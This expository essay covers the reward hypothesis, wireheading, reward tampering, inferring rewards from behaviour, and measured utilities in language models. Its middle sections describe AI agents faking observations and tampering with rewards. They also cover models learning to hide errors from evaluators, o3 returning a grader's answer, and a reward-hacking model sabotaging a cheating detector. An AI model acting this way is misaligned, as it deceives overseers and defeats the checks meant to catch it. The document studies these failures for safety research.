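Enlarging the state successfully defends the reward hypothesis for expected utility. Someone who is cautious about a total satisfies the vNM axioms, and adding one or two numbers to the state lets an expected sum of Markov rewards represent their preferences. But the utility curve specifies the goal, and the designer has to know it before writing these rewards, which deliver the utility step by step. The original rewards, which measured how much the agent received, no longer measure how much utility it gains.

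The method goes only a little beyond expected utility. Conditional value at risk violates independence, but an agent can still maximize it from a given starting point. Suppose the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of outcomes is half zeros and half tens, so its average is 5. In general, the average of the worst fifth is the highest value, over all targets $c$, of

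$$c - \frac{E\big[\max(c - G,\, 0)\big]}{0.2}.$$

A target of 10 gives $10 - 1/0.2 = 5$. Once the designer has found the best target, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below that target, and this objective is an expected utility. The agent must keep that target, even if a different one would be best for the choices that remain. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that no reward on the enlarged state can represent conditional value at risk itself, or any other objective that isn't an expected utility.

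## Whether an observed reward can stand in for a hidden state

An agent can add past reward to its state because it knows how much reward it has received, but it can't add a fact it never observes. An agent rewarded on its latest observation may therefore cover its sensor, as the cleaning agent did. Since 2011, researchers have designed several formal agents that gain nothing from such tricks. These agents all plan to maximize some quantity. A system trained with reward may not, because the reward changes the system during training and need not describe anything the system pursues.

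### An agent that can rewrite its inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealized learning agents a "delusion box", which alters observations before they reach the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$ for the box. If the world sends the observation $e$, the agent sees $d(e)$. They compared four agents and argued, without full proofs, that three of them would use the box.

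| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
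| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Mostly avoids it, because the box teaches it nothing |

Suppose honest work earns the first agent 0.6 per step out of a possible 1, and the agent assigns probability $P$ to having a working box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $0.6P + (1-P)$, even if a world without a working box would give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/1.4$, or about 71%.

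The goal-seeking agent will try the box at a much lower probability that it works, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the box can fake it in 3, the agent tries the box whenever that probability is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. This agent's utility function depends only on its observations. Replacing reward with utility doesn't help prevent this behavior unless the utility depends on something other than what the agent observes.

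The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can also change the agent's program, an ideal agent of this kind can behave exactly like one whose only goal is survival. It already receives the maximum reward, so it only has to keep its program intact.

### Utility over an inferred world

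In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reward-maximizing agents will change their surroundings to get reward, whether or not doing so achieves what their designers wanted. Dewey proposed agents that are unsure which utility function is right and average over the candidates, giving more weight to those their experience supports.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. If $q$ is the most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

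$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

This is again an expected utility under current beliefs, but now the agent has to learn the model too. In Hibbard's example, some dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and counts them as happy. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees without changing this belief. Similarly, the agent's history includes its decision to use a delusion box, so its model treats the box's observations as false.

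The difficulty is that the designer has to write $u_q$ before the agent has learned $q$. Hibbard suggests describing what matters in terms the agent can later match to its model, for example by giving a person's name, address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works in general.

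It also requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for instance, may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This reply is fair for models that are wrong about everyday objects. It is less reassuring for a model that is right about nearly everything except the one variable that the utility function uses, because a planner will look for situations in which the model overestimates the planner's success.

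### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function. In their model, the state $s$ includes the condition of the agent's sensors. A judge who knows the true utility function $u^*$ assesses the state and gives an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the function $d_s$ represents the sensors' effect on the signal.

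Let $B$ be the agent's beliefs about what will happen, and $C$ its beliefs about which utility function is right. Everitt and Hutter define three ways to value an action $a$:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r,$$

$$V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s),$$

$$V_{\text{learning}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,\Big[\sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)\Big].$$

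The first agent maximizes reward. The second maximizes a utility function written by the designer. The third infers the utility function from the reward. When it receives $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the candidate functions that assign the value $r$ to $s$.

The third agent is no better than the first. Every candidate utility function it keeps gives $s$ the value $r$, so their average is also $r$, and the third formula reduces to the first. For example, a chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it has two candidate utility functions. Both give the neutral position 0. The correct one, which has probability 2/3, gives a loss −1, and the other gives it +1. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only the wrong candidate fits the sensor reading. The program then assigns that candidate probability 1 and values the loss at +1.

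Everitt and Hutter remove this incentive by allowing only actions that satisfy

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. The left side is the probability that the sensor will report $r$, and the right side is the probability that the state is really worth $r$. With the sensor fixed at 1, the program is certain to see a 1 after a loss, but the probability that a loss is worth 1 is only 1/3, so the rule forbids this action. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but it is worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

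To see why the rule works in general, average the agent's future beliefs over the rewards it might see:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = C(u).$$

The third formula then becomes $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which doesn't contain the reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action in order to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction.

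This rule spares the designer from listing every way of cheating. It does allow some broken sensors, such as one stuck at 0 when the agent is in the neutral position, where a working sensor would also read 0, but the agent has no reason to break the sensor this way. In a toy world with 20 states, the reward maximizer always chose a sensor fault that reported the highest reward. The constrained agent worked out $C$ from two states in which the sensor was known to work, and under most settings the rule allowed only actions that kept the sensor working.

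The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open longer problems, where an agent would have the most to gain from shaping what it later learns.

### Changing the reward program or its data

In most real systems, a program computes the reward from sensor data. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with this process. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program, or the feedback that trains the program. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it feeds false data to an unchanged program, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to make it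 appear that it has arrived. An agent can also exploit a badly written reward function without tampering, while the program runs unaltered on correct data.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

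| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| The reward it will actually receive | Switches both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Future reward as its present program would score it, knowing that a new program would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The same, but planning as if its program will never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
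| The reward the user intended, with the correction as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Reward under the program that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this program would reward diamonds, and collects them |

The second agent has no incentive to raise its score artificially, but it protects a mistake from correction. The third accepts correction because it doesn't foresee it, but for the same reason it won't protect its program from accidents. The fourth depends on the designer's assumptions about how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants, and it can't check those assumptions against data because it never observes the intended reward. It might also go too far in collecting evidence, for example by forcing the user to answer questions.

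These results assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption can fail, for instance if an agent changes its program to convince others it will cooperate.

None of the five designs stops an agent from tampering with its inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only a few squares at a time and can, in effect, stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. If some fixed plan performs the task, a reward that depends on the full history can always prevent this tampering, because the program can withhold reward from any agent that departs from the plan. But this method requires the designer to know the plan, and a designer who knows it has little need for a learning agent.

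Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs is more practical, but the reward program must then interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in success as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one as (0.1, 0.9). The same program would reward the opposite outcome. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend combining a belief-based reward with one of the designs that protect the reward program, because each prevents a problem that the other does not.

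### People as sensors

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which evaluators compare examples of behaviour and the system learns a reward from their choices. The reward therefore depends on what the evaluators observe, and they may not see everything that happened.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens if the system treats such feedback as if the evaluator had seen everything. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected return, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average return that the evaluator would infer from what they see. Training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. The evaluator may overestimate some histories and underestimate others, which leads to two kinds of failure relative to a better policy:

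- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates more on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates less on average, but $J$ is lower.

Suppose an assistant is installing software and the evaluator reads only the log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping the installation 0, failure with a visible error −2, and failure with a hidden error −4. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a one-quarter chance that the assistant hid an error and a three-quarters chance that it skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −1, which is better than the −2 for a visible error.

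| What the assistant does | True value, $J$ | Value to the evaluator, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and show any error | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide any error | 1 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The incentive to hide them would disappear if the evaluator instead put the chance of a hidden error above one half.

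But an evaluator's suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose a second package always installs correctly and leaves the log empty, a result worth 6. The assistant can also print a long report that proves it did the work but wastes the reader's time, which lowers the value to 5. If the evaluator thinks an empty log is just as likely to mean that the assistant did nothing, they value it at 3, and the assistant learns to print the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting with their adviser reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

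They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a worse policy over a truly optimal one. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its average overestimate must be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

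Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps a learner find the best policy but doesn't guarantee it. In four tests with simulated evaluators, standard training never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluators' beliefs found it three times, once by luck. Even that learner can't detect differences in reward that never affect the feedback. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks both settings are equally likely, success could be worth 6 under either setting, or 2 with errors shown and 10 with errors hidden, and the feedback would be the same because both cases average 6. The learner can't distinguish these cases however many comparisons it sees, and it would hide errors if it settled on the second.

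### What evaluators believe

The effect also appears with real people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which people with limited time or expertise judged answers from language models before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the models better at convincing these people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

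Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback based on what the evaluator believes. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. Their approval was correct as a judgement about grasping, so the system should treat it as approval of grasping.

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by the strength of a few features. If an evaluator sees $o$, believes that feature $\omega$ is present to the degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, and values that feature at $R_\omega$, their judgement is

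$$\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

The true return depends on the actual strength of each feature, not the strength the evaluator believes it has. Suppose the features are speed and correctness, and an evaluator always believes that a program is as correct as it is fast. Their judgements then reveal only the sum of the values they place on speed and correctness. Their judgement of a single program that they believe to be fast but wrong is enough to separate the two values. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the return if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. This assumes that the learner knows the features and the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest approximating both with the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

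Evaluators can also be wrong about the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver. Suppose a risky first move leads to a choice between winning 1 and losing 1, while the safe move gives 0. An evaluator who expects the agent to choose badly 10% of the time values the risky move at 0.8. If the agent actually chooses badly 60% of the time, the move is worth −0.2. In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences by changing what they believed about the agent's abilities. In their simulations, evaluators often did harm by assuming the agent would act perfectly. So even an evaluator who sees every step may not know how often the agent will choose badly, and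 the better behaviour depends on that.

Another approach is to check more of the record. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models alongside a monitor that reads every action and is rewarded for exposing deception, while a separate verifier checks its accusations. On a simulated shopping task, the models beat the best alternative method by 39.8% in completing the task without deception. The approach still needs a verifier that is right often enough to rank honest accusations above false ones.

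### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they calculate that it will bring more reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training doesn't produce such agents by default. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the system's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

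The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The system doesn't need to predict the reward or even represent it. Actions it never tries have no effect on its training. If a robot covers its sensor on average once in a million steps, it will probably never do so in a thousand steps of training, and meanwhile it may learn to steer towards tidy rooms. Turner argues that such a robot could later understand that covering the sensor brings more reward and still refuse to do it, because the extra reward would train it to stop tidying.

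Turner's argument is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because they describe an agent whose goal is reward, while Turner asks whether using reward as a training signal creates such an agent. Turner's argument is weaker for systems that plan with an explicit prediction of their reward.

Human behavior provides some evidence that an agent need not pursue the reward it would observe. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would reward. According to the essay, they judge plans by a learned value function, which the reward can correct only after they have acted. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function.

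The same essay argues that this offers little comfort, because with more training the learned values fit the reward more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward penalizes lying only when someone notices, a well-trained system may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Recent models exploit mistakes in their scoring. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, in one case by finding the grader's answer and returning it. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of software tasks, where the model usually had no access to the scoring code. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, its answer was no, so the cheating was not simply a misunderstanding of the task.

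These figures are evidence against the hopeful reading of Turner's argument, that training for a task mostly produces systems that care about the task. They don't show that o3 pursues reward. METR tested o3 after training, so cheating earned the model no reward and didn't change its parameters. o3 may have learned to seek high scores because they came with reward in training, which would explain the results just as well as a desire for reward.

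A 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic separates the two roles of reward more directly. They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat the tests, and it learned to do so. As Li and colleagues describe, when the model was then asked to build a detector for such cheating, it could produce a plausible one deliberately designed to miss subtle cases. MacDiarmid and colleagues found such sabotage in 12% of attempts. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded the same cheating both times, so the reward alone can't have determined what the model came to pursue.

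## Whether choices reveal a utility function or a reward function

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to infer its objective. In practice, inferring a utility function takes different data from inferring a reward function, although the same data should determine both if expected utility and expected cumulative reward are equivalent. Choices among lotteries determine a vNM utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, whereas behaviour in a single environment leaves an arbitrary number in the reward function for every state.

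### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can change a reward a great deal without changing how it ranks policies. Take any bounded potential function $\Phi$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Along an endless history that starts in $s_0$, the additions come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

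Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in an endless task is the special case where $\Phi$ is $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

In the bus engine example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a high-mileage engine stays that way until the manager replaces it. High mileage has a potential of 2, and low mileage has a potential of 0. A low-mileage engine becomes high-mileage half the time, so the average potential after keeping it is 1, and the reward for keeping it rises from 1 to $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$.

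| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a low-mileage engine | 1 | 1.9 |
| Replace a low-mileage engine | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep a high-mileage engine | 0.2 | 0 |
| Replace a high-mileage engine | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The low-mileage state is still worth 5.34, and the high-mileage state falls from 4.31 to 2.31. The best policy is still to replace the engine only at high mileage. Someone watching the manager couldn't tell which column the manager was maximizing, however long they watched. If they saw only the best policy, and not how the manager ranks the others, they would know even less, because a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal.

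The two columns can recommend different actions when the environment changes. Suppose the supplier starts sending high-mileage engines 30% of the time. Under the original rewards, a manager with a worn engine gets about 2.22 from replacing it once and then keeping whatever arrives, and 2 from never replacing it, so the manager should go on replacing engines. Under the shaped rewards, the same two plans are worth −0.32 and 0, so the manager should stop. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem still holds if the added term depends on the engine that actually arrives, but the table uses averages of that term over the supplier's earlier deliveries, which are no longer correct.

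Bowling and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their agent ranks lotteries over all finite histories, including histories that never occur in its environment. For example, the manager could be asked to choose between closing the depot today and running a worn engine for one more period before closing the depot. The extra period is worth 0.2 under the original rewards and 0 under the shaped ones, so a manager with the original rewards prefers to stay open and a manager with the shaped ones is indifferent. If the depot never closes, the manager never makes this choice in practice, so an observer can learn the preference only by asking.

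### How economists met the problem

Economists faced the same ambiguity when they tried to infer people's costs and tastes from records of their decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work, which builds on Rust's 1987 model of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines.

Rust first had to deal with a different obstacle. The Bellman equation normally prescribes one action in each state, but real managers who see the same mileage sometimes replace the engine and sometimes don't. Rust assumed that the manager also notices things missing from the analyst's records, such as an odd noise or an idle mechanic. These add a random shock to the reward for each action. The manager always takes the best action given the shocks, and the choice looks random only to the analyst. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel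 distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the probability of each action and the value of each state are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}}, \qquad V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma},$$

where $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')]$ and $\sigma$ measures the size of the shocks. The first formula is known as the logit or softmax rule. The second replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version, which gives the "soft" Bellman equation. To estimate the rewards, the analyst guesses them, solves for $V$, compares the predicted probabilities with the records, and adjusts the guess.

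The choice probabilities reveal only differences in $Q$ between actions. If the manager replaces worn engines 80% of the time, then $Q$ is higher for replacing than for keeping by $\sigma \ln 4$, or about $1.39\sigma$. That is one number, but the state has two unknown rewards. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out the consequences in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) states the result that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state. This holds even if the analyst has unlimited data and already knows $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and the transition probabilities.

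As an extreme case, Rawat and Rust point out that when $\sigma = 1$, the reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ always fits the choices perfectly. For the worn engine, this reward is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for replacing and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for keeping. The value of the state is then $\ln(0.8 + 0.2) = 0$, as it is for every other state. So a manager who plans years ahead produces the same records as one who assigns zero value to every future state.

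The usual remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Kang calls this a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because the assumption doesn't affect the fit to past behaviour but can distort predictions of behaviour under new conditions. Suppose an analyst correctly sets the cost of replacing a low-mileage engine at 0.5 but assumes replacing a worn one costs 2.5. The analyst will recover exactly the shaped column of the table and fit the old records perfectly, but will predict too few replacements when the supplier gets worse.

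The ambiguity does little harm for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The ambiguity matters more to economists who want to predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Denmark's high tax on new cars had hardly varied, so Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences to predict the effects of lowering it. They concluded that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions.

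Better data can also remove most of the ambiguity. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough between them. Observing the bus manager with both suppliers would therefore be enough, provided the manager knows how reliable each supplier is.

That proviso matters because choices depend on beliefs as well as rewards. A manager who keeps a worn engine may find replacement expensive, or may think the engine has years left. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that instead treated the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and inferred what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve.

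### Private information or a taste for randomness

Machine learning researchers arrived at Rust's equations from a different starting point. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations so that a program can learn from that reward. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues added a principle for choosing among them. Their method looks for a policy that matches the expert on chosen averages, such as distance driven on motorways, and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures this randomness. An agent that follows such a policy behaves as if it received an entropy bonus at every step on top of its reward.

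Kang proves that this agent and Rust's manager (with $\sigma = 1$) have the same values and the same choice probabilities. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 each, the agent with the bonus values the choice at 1.69. Rust's manager also gets 1.69 on average, by taking whichever action has the better shock that day. The manager's extra 0.69 comes from private information and the agent's is a reward for randomizing, but no record of their choices can distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people would care about entropy for its own sake.

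Pitis's 2026 axioms reconcile the bonus with expected utility by limiting independence to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms govern the agent's own choices. One of these is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from vNM independence despite the name. It says that the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, and not on what else is available. Call that ratio $\psi(d)$ for a difference $d$. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, so

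$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

If better actions are also more likely, $\psi$ must be an exponential, and this gives the softmax rule.

The axiom that ties an action's probability to the value the agent would lose without it then determines the size of the bonus. Under the soft Bellman equation, two actions worth 1 each are together worth $1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$, and three are worth $1 + \ln 3 \approx 2.10$. Removing one action lowers the value by 0.69 when there are two and by 0.41 when there are three. The agent chooses each action with probability $1/2$ in the first case and $1/3$ in the second, and both probabilities equal $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the agent averaged the actions' values instead, removing one would lose nothing in either case, so no rule could give both probabilities from the loss alone. Pitis's axioms, together with the requirement that improving an option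 never makes the agent worse off, yield the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

Pitis concedes that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable in itself. Rust's model explains this without limiting independence, because a manager who sees the shocks is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Softmax behaviour is therefore not evidence that an agent violates independence. The axiom about irrelevant alternatives also gives odd results when options are near-duplicates. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the eleventh answer 9%.

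### Learning a reward from comparisons

To turn people's comparisons of a language model's answers into a reward, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the softmax rule for two options, with no future to consider. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the idea that a single utility lies behind such comparisons back to the vNM theorem. But the theorem derives the scale of utility from attitudes to lotteries, whereas the Bradley–Terry model derives it from how often people disagree with each other or with themselves.

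The two scales can differ widely. Suppose people pick chocolate over an apple 95% of the time and an apple over a banana 60% of the time. The formula puts chocolate $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ above the apple and the apple $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ above the banana. If the scale is set so that the banana is 0 and chocolate is 1, the apple gets 0.12. Yet the apple's vNM utility for the same people, which comes from choices among lotteries, may be 0.6. In that case they prefer the apple to a fair coin flip between chocolate and a banana, but a program that maximizes the expected learned reward would swap their apple for the flip, because it scores the flip at 0.5 and the apple at 0.12.

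The vNM method relies on consistent answers, but they are a problem for the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone always picks chocolate over the apple, no finite difference in utility fits the data, and the choices reveal the order of the options but not the scale of their utilities. To learn a vNM utility, the developer has to include lotteries among the options.

Other parts of the learned reward are arbitrary too. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, much as a shaping term leaves one free number per state. As Pitis points out, choices also determine only the product of the reward's scale and a parameter for how consistently people choose, so doubling one and halving the other fits equally well. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, because the axiom about irrelevant alternatives requires an exponential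 only when there are three or more options. A normal curve would give the apple 0.13.

The formula also assumes that people can always compare the two options. According to Drago and colleagues, developers commonly discard a comparison if the person can't decide. They propose recording "incomparable" as an answer and learning a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety. But they prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex fitting problem, so a standard search may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

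### Utility in language models' choices

Researchers have also used comparisons to test whether language models have utility functions of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs taken from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", presenting each pair in both orders. They then treated each outcome's utility as a random draw from its own bell curve, so that the outcome with the higher draw is preferred.

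Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples violated transitivity, compared with 25% for random choices. This is evidence of a stable ranking, but it doesn't test expected utility, which concerns lotteries.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model's choices implied for a lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models. They found the same when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and the prizes were wins by individual candidates. There the correlation between the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −67.6%. The scale of these utilities came from how inconsistently the models chose, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and such a scale need not predict choices between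 lotteries. It predicted them better in more capable models, which is evidence for expected utility, but the correlation doesn't show how small the gap became.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for something closer to a reward function. They used 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led to two possible endings with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of all four states came closer to a value function computed from rewards on the endings. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when working hard made a promotion less likely. They also tested choices over longer delays, where a standard return with a constant discount factor requires an exponential discount curve. When GPT-4o chose between \$1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its discounting closely, but an exponential curve did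 not. The exponential fit was worse in larger models, so their choices moved further from a discounted sum of rewards as they grew, although they moved closer to expected utility.

Later studies support the basic finding about pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated vNM utilities for money from models' decisions to accept or decline contracts, using each model's own estimate of its chance of success. All the utilities rose with wealth. The models were less averse to risk when they had lost money, a pattern people also show.

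Other results are less favourable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely satisfied six conditions of utility theory, but independence of irrelevant alternatives was the weakest of these across all the models. Mazeika and colleagues' main test couldn't have detected this, because it offered only two options at a time. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that the order of the options still influenced the larger models' choices, and that a logit model couldn't be fitted to the smaller ones.

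It is also unclear whether a model's utilities stay the same across situations. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and found that its utilities changed little across seven languages, different wordings and long software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. An exchange rate measured in one context may therefore not hold in another.

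Nearly all these tests measure which outcome a model says it prefers, but the model may not act on that preference. When Mazeika and colleagues posed open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that, in the newer models it tested, utilities predicted stated choices well but did not act as incentives.
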